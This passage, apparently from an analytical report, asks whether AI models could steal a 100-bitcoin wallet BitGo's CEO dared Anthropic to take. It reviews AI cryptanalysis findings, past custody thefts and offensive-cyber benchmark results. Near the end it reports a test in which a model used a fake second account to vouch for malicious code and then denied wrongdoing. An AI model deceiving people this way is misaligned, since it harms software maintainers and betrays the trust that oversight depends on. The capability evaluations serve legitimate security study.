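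All three keys also depend on the elliptic curve secp256k1. If somebody found a fast way to solve the discrete logarithm problem on that curve, spreading the keys across more vaults or institutions would not help.

### AI's first results against cryptography

On 28 July, four days before Belshe's post, Anthropic published evidence that its models can find flaws in the design of cryptography as well as in the software that implements it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

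Claude Mythos Preview, an early Mythos model, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. It ran as a group of cooperating agents, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but not whether anyone could find such a symmetry. One agent dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible. Another worked it out, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that it succeeded.

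For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the scheme's designers withdrew it from the competition.

The same model improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, by a factor of 200 to 800. AES scrambles data in ten rounds at the key size Anthropic studied, and the attack works against only seven. It also requires encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which is infeasible in practice. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's quantum plan assumes some algorithms break* (2026) points out that the cryptocurrency industry uses AES to encrypt wallet files. A break of the full cipher could therefore expose stored private keys, but Anthropic's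 result is far from such a break.

Neither attack affects Bitcoin's signatures, which use an elliptic curve. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and Bitcoin's developers had no plans to adopt it. But custodians should worry about how suddenly estimates of the work needed to break a scheme can fall. If somebody found a method that halved the exponent for secp256k1, from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, the 10¹³ years calculated above would shrink to 18 seconds. This is much less likely than it was for HAWK, because mathematicians have been attacking elliptic-curve cryptography since the 1980s. The AES work gives some support to that distinction, since AES is one of the most heavily studied ciphers and Mythos Preview made a modest gain on a weakened version of it.

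### Belshe and Drake

Justin Drake is a senior researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a rival cryptocurrency. In Protos' *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake*, he predicts that AI will break elliptic-curve cryptography within "months", possibly before quantum computers can. Belshe disagreed about AI in the October remarks that Singh reported, but he agreed with Drake that owners should begin protecting their wallets now, citing the threat from quantum computers.

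Drake wants owners to move their coins to new addresses that have never signed a transfer, and to leave them there. Only a hash of the information needed to check a signature is typically public for such an address. The public keys appear when the owner first spends from it. Until then, an attacker who can calculate private keys from public ones has no public key to start from, and would presumably begin with older wallets whose public keys are already on the ledger. Protos remarks that Drake had rediscovered standard advice. In 2008, Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, recommended using a new pair of keys for every transaction.

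Belshe's prize may already have had this protection. The address had sent no coins when IBTimes UK checked it. If it is the usual kind that contains only a hash, nobody could have read its public keys from the ledger. But BitGo's systems hold the public keys for its clients' wallets, so an attacker inside those systems might find them. The protection also ends when the owner spends. A transfer waits some minutes before the network records it, and an attacker who could calculate the private keys in that time could send a competing transfer. Drake accepts that leaving his "bunker mode" safely will require cryptography that Bitcoin doesn't yet have.

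Quantum computers pose a separate problem. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem efficiently with Shor's algorithm, but it is uncertain when anyone will build one. In March Drake co-wrote a Google paper estimating that breaking Bitcoin's type of signature would take 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of such a machine. According to Protos, the paper cut earlier estimates of the necessary hardware twentyfold. In June Drake gave a 10% chance that quantum computers would crack major forms of cryptography by 2030, and 50% by 2032.

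Bitcoin's developers are discussing how to protect it from quantum computers. One proposal, BIP-360, would create quantum-resistant addresses using three algorithms that NIST has approved, so that users could fall back on another if one failed. A companion proposal, BIP-361, would freeze more than a third of all bitcoin, according to CoinDesk. Neither would hinder a thief trying to take the 100 bitcoin in 2026 with an ordinary computer.

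### The autumn discoveries

On 30 November Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum algorithm for attacking lattice problems. These problems underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards that NIST approved to replace cryptography that quantum computers could break. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, explained that the algorithm's running time grows only a little faster than a polynomial with the size of the problem, so specialists can no longer regard some of the main lattice problems as hard for quantum computers in theory. In practice the algorithm appears to have so much fixed overhead that it would be useless even on a working quantum computer.

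Financial Watch's *Bitcoin Unaffected by Anthropic Encryption Finding, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that 21 independent cryptographers reviewed the result and described the attack's scale as "galactic". At today's key sizes, the attack is much slower than earlier ones. Rob Hamilton, who runs the custody firm AnchorWatch, said the result had "zero impact" on Bitcoin. He is right about Bitcoin's current signatures, but the result could affect what replaces them. Bloomberg's *Crypto crisis deepens as Bitcoin fails to offer refuge* calls lattice cryptography a potential successor to Bitcoin's current system, and a successor that looks weaker in theory is harder to choose with confidence. Developers are also studying hash-based signatures, which rely on different mathematics.

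Two days later the NSA urged the operators of American national security systems to move to the new standards immediately, citing discoveries by AI companies. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies didn't name the affected systems or publish their methods, and said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

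Bitcoin's curve could be among them. The filtered evidence available to the public is hard to interpret, and specialists disagree about it. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He noticed that the NSA asks operators to look for any use of elliptic curves other than two larger ones, but still accepts RSA, an older system, as a stopgap. He doesn't mention Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, but it is the same size as the common curves he discusses, P-256 and Curve25519, and the NSA's wording would cover it.

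Ryan Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less alarmed by the same list. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified one of those larger curves and RSA with long keys, so the agency might have written much the same list without any new attack. That weakens Valsorda's best evidence. The Block's *Elon Musk says Bitcoin is safe 'for now' as cryptography concerns spread* (2026) quotes Adam Back, who heads the Bitcoin company Blockstream, as saying that the advisory did not show a break of 256-bit curves. It also quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the findings and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs attention.

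Elliptic curves are at least a serious candidate, because the companies' remedy is to adopt standards that rest on different mathematics and mainly replace RSA, elliptic curves and a few related systems. But a weakness can fall far short of a usable attack. Even a method a million times faster than the best published one would need about ten million years to find one of Bitcoin's private keys at 10¹⁸ steps a second. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who runs the consultancy Symbolic Software, told Bloomberg that officials would probably have handled the disclosure differently if cryptocurrencies were in immediate danger, because the NSA would want to avert a financial crisis.

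Belshe's confidence in October was reasonable given the published evidence, but it is harder to share after December. Drake's forecast has gained some support, though nobody has publicly shown that AI can break elliptic-curve cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic already knew of any such weakness when Belshe invited it to take the coins.

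## How have well-protected wallets been robbed?

Thieves have emptied wallets that required several signatures, and wallets whose keys had never been online, without breaking Bitcoin's cryptography. One of the largest of these thefts, in 2016, was from a BitGo customer.

### Bitfinex, 2016

Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange, switched to BitGo's multi-signature wallets about a year before the theft. CoinDesk's *What the Bitfinex Hack Means for Bitcoin Multi-Sig Security* quotes Giancarlo Devasini, Bitfinex's chief financial officer, as writing that with these wallets it "becomes impossible for our users to lose their bitcoins" through a hack. BitGo's Belshe said the arrangement "makes breaches such as those of Mt. Gox impossible", according to Brave New Coin's *Bitcoin exchange Bitfinex integrates BitGo following recent hack*.

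Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, collapsed in 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of bitcoin over several years without telling its customers. If Belshe meant hidden losses, he had a point, because Bitfinex's customers now had separate wallets on the public ledger and could see coins leave. But Bitfinex was robbed a year later, so he was wrong if he meant theft.

In August 2016 a thief took 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million, from Bitfinex in little more than three hours. Ilya Lichtenstein admitted in 2023 that he was the hacker, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison in November 2024 for conspiring to launder the proceeds. According to court documents cited by the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, in *Bitfinex Hacker Sentenced in Money Laundering Conspiracy Involving Billions in Stolen Cryptocurrency*, Lichtenstein broke into Bitfinex's network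 and fraudulently authorised more than 2,000 transfers. He then deleted access credentials and log files that might have exposed him.

The prosecutors' statement doesn't mention BitGo, whose signature should have been one of the two on each transfer. *How the Bitfinex Heist Could Have Been Avoided* (2016), published on the security blog Hacking Distributed just after the theft, made what it called a blind guess that the hacker had probably taken Bitfinex's keys and the access it used to request BitGo's signatures. The post added that the hacker would also have needed a way past BitGo's daily limits.

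A confidential investigation by Ledger Labs, a Canadian consultancy working for Bitfinex's owner, later supported much of that guess. Reporters at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) obtained a version of it. OCCRP's *Confidential Report Flags Bitfinex Security Lapses in Huge 2016 Hack* (2023) says that Bitfinex had put two of its three security keys on one device. According to Ledger Labs, the hacker took two security tokens and needed less than a minute to raise the daily limit. Bitfinex had no list of approved destinations for withdrawals, and it kept no logs outside the server, which would explain why Lichtenstein deleted the ones there.

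The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs gives a different account in *Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather "Razzlekhan" Morgan Sentenced In The Bitfinex Case* (2024), saying that Lichtenstein bypassed BitGo's approval and never triggered it. This is hard to reconcile with the raised limit. If he had held two signing keys, he would not have needed BitGo and would have had no reason to change a limit that only BitGo enforced. The raised limit suggests that he had one signing key and the credentials for giving BitGo instructions, and that BitGo's system added the second signature automatically. TRM Labs may mean something similar by a bypass, that nobody at BitGo had to approve anything. Its account deserves some weight because the agent who led the federal investigation now works there, but it doesn't explain how the bypass worked.

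If that reconstruction is right, BitGo's co-signing worked as configured but stopped almost nothing, because the thief had the client's credentials as well as a signing key. It would have blocked a thief who had only the key, but it delayed this one by perhaps a minute and then signed ten or more transfers a minute for three hours.

The reconstruction relies heavily on a leaked document that OCCRP could not independently corroborate. It is also unclear whether the device holding two keys was the one the hacker compromised. Ledger Labs concluded from internet addresses that the attack probably came from Poland. The thief was from New York, though he could have routed his connection through another country. Bitfinex told OCCRP that the analysis was incomplete and incorrect. In a public statement, Bitfinex (2023) rejected OCCRP's findings and reserved the right to give a full account once the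 courts had finished.

In the first days after the hack, Bitfinex and BitGo both said that BitGo was not at fault, CoinDesk reported. Two weeks later, Bitfinex announced that one critical failure had been a security breach of BitGo's wallet service, and suspended its use of the service, according to *The Aftermath of the Bitfinex Hack* (2016), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. In 2023 Bitfinex told OCCRP of evidence of negligence by "other counterparties", which it did not name. BitGo declined to comment and did not specifically dispute the leaked findings. It had little reason to dispute them, since they blamed Bitfinex for ignoring controls that BitGo had proposed.

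It would not be much comfort to the customers that BitGo's own servers may have stayed secure.

A second signature protects a wallet only if the second signer would sometimes refuse, and BitGo's system checked each transfer against rules that anyone with Bitfinex's credentials could apparently rewrite. Extra keys on Bitfinex's machines would not have changed that. A fixed list of destinations, a day's delay before higher limits took effect, or a key whose holder had to be telephoned would have helped. After the theft, Bitfinex moved its funds to multi-signature cold storage.

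American investigators eventually recovered most of the coins, also without breaking any cryptography. Lichtenstein had kept the private keys in files in an online account. Once agents got into it in early 2022, they could seize about 94,000 bitcoin, by then worth $3.6 billion.

### A flaw in BitGo's threshold wallets

In December 2022 Fireblocks, which sells competing custody technology, privately told BitGo of a flaw in BitGo's code for a newer kind of wallet, used mainly for Ethereum. These wallets relied on threshold signatures, a form of multi-party computation.

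To sign, the parties exchange intermediate values. A dishonest party can send malformed values that make the other side's replies leak information about its share of the key. The standard defence is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a value is well formed without revealing the secret behind it. Fireblocks found that BitGo's software left out proofs that the protocol required, so an attacker who controlled one side of the exchange could work out the whole key. Fireblocks demonstrated this on a wallet of its own.

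BitGo suspended the affected service within days, issued a fix in February 2023 and required clients to update by mid-March, when Fireblocks published its findings. Nobody has publicly reported a theft through the flaw. Fireblocks had a commercial interest in embarrassing a rival, but the suspension suggests that BitGo also took the problem seriously.

Because of the flaw, BitGo's threshold wallets, which were supposed to need two parties, could in effect need only one. Adding more shares would not have helped if the same faulty program had handled all of them. The flaw did not affect BitGo's ordinary multi-signature bitcoin wallets, whose signers don't exchange secret-dependent values.

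### Bybit, 2025

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether, Ethereum's currency, from the exchange Bybit. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded, and the FBI attributed it to North Korea. The ether came from a cold wallet that required several people to sign transactions.

The thieves took control of Bybit's cold wallet without stealing the signers' keys. They compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to prepare and approve transfers, and used it to alter the web page where Bybit's staff reviewed those transfers. The page showed a routine transfer to another of the exchange's own wallets, but the transaction the signers approved handed over control of the cold wallet. The signers' hardware devices received the real transaction but showed it in a form that people could not readily interpret.

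Every signature was genuine, so the network accepted the transaction. Having more than three signers would have helped only if at least one had checked the transaction another way, such as with a separate program on a separate machine, rather than relying on the same false page.

This is close to the attack on a cold self-custody BitGo wallet in which someone alters the draft transaction before it reaches the offline machine. Bitcoin transfers are simpler than Ethereum's programmable ones, and a signing device can usually display the destination and amount, so a careful signer is more likely to notice the change. But the signer still needs a trustworthy source for the correct destination.

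### Coldcard, 2026

The most recent thefts were under way when Belshe issued his challenge. Coldcard, a small device made by the Canadian company Coinkite, creates private keys and keeps them offline. It generates a seed, a random number that the owner writes down as a list of ordinary words, and calculates the wallet's private keys from it. Anyone who learns the seed can calculate the same keys.

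The seed was meant to have 128 bits of randomness, or 2¹²⁸ equally likely values. Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) explains that a change of software library in March 2021 made the device generate seeds with an ordinary software generator instead of its hardware random number generator. The software generator starts from fairly predictable values, such as the device's identifiers and timings. Coinkite's developers had set an option to zero to switch the software generator off, but the safety check tested only whether the option existed, not its value, so the faulty version passed.

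Coinkite's preliminary estimate is that this left about 40 bits of randomness on the older models and about 72 on the newer ones:

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² possible seeds

2⁷² ≈ 4.7 × 10²¹

At an illustrative rate of a million guesses a second, one computer would take about 13 days to try every seed an affected older device could produce. For the newer models, it would take about 150 million years, which is a large margin against one machine but well short of what Coinkite had promised. A thief can compare each guessed seed with the whole public ledger, so he doesn't have to choose a victim in advance.

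The thieves never touched the devices. They regenerated the private keys on their own computers, according to Coldcard's *Current Security Status* page. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, dates the first thefts to 29 July, and Protos' *A timeline of Coldcard's $85M bitcoin theft* (2026) places them at 01:10 UTC on 30 July. Both dates can be right, because it was still the evening of 29 July in North America.

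By 3 August, the thieves had moved about 1,816 bitcoin, worth nearly $116 million, from more than 5,200 addresses. *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026) takes this count, the latest detailed one, from Galaxy Research and divides it into four waves. In 41 minutes on 30 July, the thieves took about 1,083 bitcoin from 1,196 addresses, or roughly 0.9 bitcoin per address. In the third wave, they took 208 bitcoin from 1,912 addresses, or about 0.11 per address, so they seem to have emptied the richest wallets first. The flaw was public by then, so different people may have carried out different waves. Investigators had not linked the thefts to any group.

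More keys would have helped here. Grigera Naón reports that one 25-minute sweep hit about 500 single-signature wallets, each of which could be emptied by guessing one seed. In a two-of-three wallet with one key from a Coldcard and the others from different makers' devices, guessing the Coldcard's seed would have given the thief only one of the two signatures needed. Three keys from three affected Coldcards would have been a much weaker defence, as would a BitGo self-custody wallet whose user and backup keys both came from one faulty program.

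Some owners were safe because they had rolled dice to add their own randomness when they created the seed. A fair die gives log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits per roll, so 50 rolls give about 129 bits, enough to make up entirely for the generator's failure. Most owners had no obvious reason to do this. *Why the latest Bitcoin hack hurt more than most* (Roberts, 2026) describes the victims as experienced, security-conscious people who had kept their coins in cold storage as experts advised, and blames the manufacturer's negligence, not Bitcoin.

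### Did an AI model find the Coldcard flaw?

The suggestion came from Coinkite, which wrote that because the source code had always been public, "we have to assume that someone used AI" to review old versions and found the bug. Coinkite's co-founder, known as NVK, told Bitcoin Magazine on 31 July that AI-assisted review could now find hidden bugs faster than the industry's most experienced experts. *Origin Unknown*, from the newsletter scenarica, quotes both remarks and points out that no named researcher had corroborated the idea and that Coinkite had an obvious interest in it. Coinkite would look less careless for missing the bug for five years if finding it had required new AI tools.

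Coinkite's own experience doesn't support the theory very well. A few weeks before the thefts, it had checked its code with what it considered one of the best available models, which found nothing serious. *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation* reports that Coinkite tested several frontier models after the thefts, including Claude Fable, Kimi K3 and Codex 5.6, and that none of them caught the flaw.

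Others reported better results. In *Coldcard's Five-Year Vulnerability*, wublock writes that users claimed Claude Code had found the faulty path in about eight minutes and another model, GLM-5.2, in about 20. Nobody had independently reproduced those tests, and the users had not fully disclosed their code and settings. Bitcoin Optech provides stronger evidence, reporting that several developers reproduced the attack immediately with the help of frontier models. But these developers already knew that the flaw existed and roughly where it was, which made their job far easier than finding an unknown flaw in a device.

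The testers may have gotten conflicting results because they gave the model different code or instructions. The bug was in how two separately maintained pieces of software interacted, and each looked reasonable when read alone. A model that saw only one of them, or was asked only about the cryptographic code, could easily have missed it.

It is plausible, perhaps even likely, that AI helped the thieves find the Coldcard flaw. The flaw had been in public code for more than five years, and they exploited it in the summer when AI models had become very good at finding such flaws. But a patient person could also have found it, and no evidence has appeared that identifies the finder or the tools. Coldcard's maintainers updated their status page after the start of October, but it doesn't explain how the thieves discovered the flaw. The maintainers promised a detailed technical post-mortem there,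 which had not yet come out.

### What BitGo told its investors

BitGo was more cautious in the prospectus for its share sale, dated 21 January 2026, than Belshe was in his dare. The company warned investors that it could not assure them that nobody would hack its wallets, and acknowledged that customers had suffered losses in the past. Almost every prospectus includes a warning like the first, so it reveals little about BitGo. The admission of past losses is more informative, and is consistent with the Bitfinex theft.

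In his founder's letter at the front of the same document, Belshe wrote that BitGo had remained "steady, safe, and growing" in an industry full of scandals. He listed the first commercial two-of-three multi-party computation among the company's innovations. The letter does not mention Bitfinex or the Fireblocks finding.

BitGo offers up to $250 million of insurance for assets in qualified custody, meaning custody by a regulated institution, but excludes wallets for which others hold keys. At the time of the Bitfinex deal, its clients had automatic cover of only $250,000, according to Brave New Coin. Today's limit is almost 40 times the value of the 100 bitcoin, but the policy might not apply if Belshe used a self-custody wallet. An insurer might in any case resist paying for coins whose owner had publicly invited their theft.

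BitGo has better evidence for its security than the letter's slogans. It keeps more than 95% of client assets in cold storage, which would have removed the route that Lichtenstein used. Outside auditors have also examined its controls. Kutler (2019) reported in *BitGo Bolsters Custody Case with Security Certification* that the company had received a certification called SOC 2 Type 2. That type of audit tests whether a company followed its stated controls over a period of months, but not whether a determined attacker could get around them. Auditors have also checked BitGo against the CryptoCurrency Security Standard, which Ledger Labs accused Bitfinex of violating.

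No theft from the vaults where BitGo holds all the keys has become public since the company was founded in 2013. That is a good record for a firm that had more than $100 billion in assets on its platform in September 2025, and much better evidence of security than one untouched wallet. But the record covers only the full custody service. Bitfinex, whose customers lost $71 million, was using a different BitGo product.

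These four cases can't show how often strong custody fails, since each was included because something went wrong. They do show where to expect trouble. The attackers got in through key generation, software or people rather than by breaking the cryptography. Lichtenstein obtained credentials, Bybit's thieves falsified a screen, the Coldcard thieves guessed keys made by a faulty generator, and Fireblocks found a way in through missing checks in a program. In both multi-signature thefts, the thief appears not to have collected the necessary keys one at a time from separate holders, which is the attack that a two-of-three wallet is best at stopping.

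## How well can Claude and similar models break into defended systems?

The best AI models of 2026 can find unknown flaws in widely used software, turn many of them into working attacks, and take over a well-secured simulated company network without human help. Nobody has publicly shown that they can do all this while a capable security team is watching, or that they can reliably deceive the people who approve payments. Belshe's doubts about the models' technical skill were therefore mostly misplaced, but stealing from his wallet would depend most on the abilities with the least evidence behind them.

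Most of the measurements come from models running without safeguards, on test systems with no human defenders. Anthropic could also run Claude without safeguards for Belshe's challenge, but a custodian presumably employs people to notice intruders. When Belshe posted, the strongest hacking model Anthropic had released was Mythos 5, and many of the best results come from later models, some of them OpenAI's.

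### Finding flaws

Breaking into a computer through its software starts with finding a mistake in the code. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, describes an internal test of this ability called OSS-Fuzz. The model gets one of about 830 starting points across 228 open-source projects, with no hint about what might be wrong. Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 performed about equally well, finding at least a memory error that crashes the program in 80.0%, 78.7% and 79.4% of trials, respectively. Anthropic picked starting points for which crashing inputs were already known, so these figures aren't the odds of finding a flaw in an arbitrary program.

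*CyberGym* (Wang et al., 2025) sets an easier task, in which the model has to reproduce a known flaw from a description. Across 1,507 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51% on single attempts and Mythos Preview scored 83%. Anthropic has since dropped the test because the newest models score too close to the maximum. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the current Mythos scored 89.6% on a newer test, CVE Rediscovery, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, so the ability may still be improving even though the OSS-Fuzz scores look flat.

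Old flaws and open-source projects are a fairly easy test. Irregular, the company whose misconnected exercises led to the July break-ins, also tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 86 of 226 objectives, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the makers, in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. The database flaw would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server.

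Irregular sorts its challenges by predicted difficulty, and neither model solved any in the top "Elite" group. The sorting is rough, since Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones. Still, Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular did not report whether safeguards were on.

### Turning flaws into attacks

Many flaws only crash a program. An attacker needs an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never allowed. OSS-Fuzz also grades exploits, and gives its top score when the model can redirect the program's execution. Mythos 5 got the top score on 13 targets, Mythos 5.1 on 17 and Opus 5 on four. Even 17 is only about 2% of the starting points. Some of the other flaws may have allowed nothing worse than a crash, but the gap between 80% and 2% shows how misleading counting every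 flaw found as a break-in would be.

The models do far better when they start from known flaws. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model has to build a working exploit from crashes that an earlier Claude found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla has since fixed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, Mythos 5.1 in 245 and Opus 5 in 131. Anthropic ran only the part of the browser that executes JavaScript, without the sandbox and other protective layers that an attacker would also have to get through to take over somebody's computer.

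ExploitBench, a public test, keeps more of the protections on. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, and gives points for 16 steps toward running any code the attacker likes. Anthropic ran its own models on an earlier round and gave the transcripts to the test's designers, who verified the results. Mythos 5.1 later reached the last step in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. In half of the 410 runs, the testing software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early, which raised the average from 11.80 steps to 12.61.

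GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cautions that this score may be unreliable because a model may have seen the published flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The model scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The score could have dropped because the model remembered the old flaws or because the new ones were harder. During the new test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws, which it can't have remembered.

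noze also gives Astra's score on ExploitGym, a set of nearly 900 known flaws in a wider range of software, as 42.4%. That looks like failure on most of the test until one asks how many of the flaws can be exploited at all. The test's designers put the share at 60–70% in its default setting, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress. If the middle of that range holds for OpenAI's run, then:

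0.424 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.65

So Astra would have exploited about two-thirds of the flaws that anyone could exploit.

OpenAI's most relevant result for a custodian came from assessments led by human experts. Astra built a series of exploits against a hardened browser that escaped its sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. The victim only had to open a web page file. Astra also combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. A thief with that ability could target the computer someone uses to sign transactions for a hot wallet, but would still have to get the right person to open the file.

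On this evidence, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating. The rating seems to conflict with Irregular's finding about hardened targets, but the two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's experts may have given the model more help than Irregular did. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release while it built stronger safeguards, which suggests the rating was not just advertising.

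### Taking over a network

An intruder who gets into one computer usually still has to find the target machine and get access to it, which can take dozens of steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can do this on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model works alone towards a goal. Its first well-known range, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a company with about 20 computers. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Another range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system.

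| Range | Model | Complete takeovers | Automated defences | Human defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (early version) | 3 of 10 | No | No |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (version given to partners) | 6 of 10 | No | No |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (version given to partners) | 3 of 10 | No | No |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Yes | No |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Yes | No |
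| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Yes | No |

The early results deserve less weight than they got. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* explained in April that the test ranges had no security software and that the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The success rate rose to six takeovers in ten attempts within weeks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly completed the attack on average, with Sol slightly ahead.

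Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December, is a much more serious test. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The fictional company does sensitive research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems in separate Windows domains. It encrypts or signs internal traffic, runs protective software, and gives administrators a dedicated machine for sensitive work. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) stresses that nobody planted a way in. The models started with a network connection and no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research domain. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

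According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. A thief who expected to collect 100 bitcoin could afford about 37,000 attempts at $168 each, so the cost of the model does not protect a custodian.

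AISI's caveats are substantial. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute as calling this starting position "assumed compromise". One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September onwards. All 23 successes were against one network, so although the Astra models can beat that network dependably, they may not beat others as often.

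Real networks differ from Zero Energy in other ways that would help an attacker. Zero Energy had no employees to make mistakes and none of the forgotten old machines that large organisations accumulate. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it may be more secure than many live company networks. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some share of British company networks on their own.

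AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so there are none for Claude. Mythos 5 would probably have failed the test in August, because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than Mythos 5 on The Last Ones and still failed Zero Energy every time.

Claude has improved a lot since then. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long, multi-stage attacks, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs and Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. Anthropic reports 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. Irregular measured 59% for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, but Anthropic warns that each company's scores now come from different tasks, so they don't prove that Mythos 5.2 is better. The results do make it plausible that Mythos 5.2 could solve something like Zero Energy. Belshe's scepticism about Claude was easier to defend when he posted than it is in December.

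### Live defenders and people

An intruder has plenty of time in a network with only automated defences. GPT-6.2 Astra spent 15 hours in Zero Energy on a typical run, and a security team that noticed it in the third hour could have disconnected the machines it was using. Haigh said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade "a capable security operations team", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

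Irregular's results suggest that models are improving faster at breaking into systems than at staying hidden. In its shorter exercises, GPT-6 Astra solved 52% of the evasion tasks on average, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On vulnerability research and exploitation, Astra's success rate was 100%, compared with 85% for Sol. These figures come from a single set of exercises, so the pattern may not be general.

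The accidental intrusions in July reached real organisations, but two of those organisations noticed nothing and Hugging Face caught its intruder late. Weak or slow defence is evidently common, though BitGo presumably hopes to do better.

There is even less evidence on whether these models can deceive the people who approve transfers. The best is still Mythos 5's attempt, during AISI's July tests, to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. iTnews reports that the model set up a second account and used it to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. When another user called the code malicious, the model denied any wrongdoing and claimed to have fixed an innocent mistake, while quietly substituting a new version, but the maintainer still refused the code.

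The attempt was persistent and fairly sophisticated, and it failed against someone used to judging code from strangers. One failure is weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed, particularly as nobody was trying to measure that. With BitGo's full custody service, an attacker would also have to get through a video call. None of the tests described here had a model impersonate a client to a trained operator who follows a procedure and can end the call.

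### Programs that hold money

Anthropic has directly tested whether models can steal cryptocurrency from a different kind of target, smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out according to their own code. Its 2025 benchmark, SCONE-bench, consists of 405 Ethereum contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model gets each contract's code and has to find the flaw and exploit it on a copy, and Anthropic adds up the simulated dollars stolen.

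By the following spring, the test had nothing left to measure. Epoch AI cites a remark that Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability in it, and scores the model at 100%. In Epoch AI's scoring, a contract counts as exploited if any of eight attempts works, which is generous. A model that succeeded on half of its single attempts would succeed at least once in eight tries with probability:

1 − 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.996

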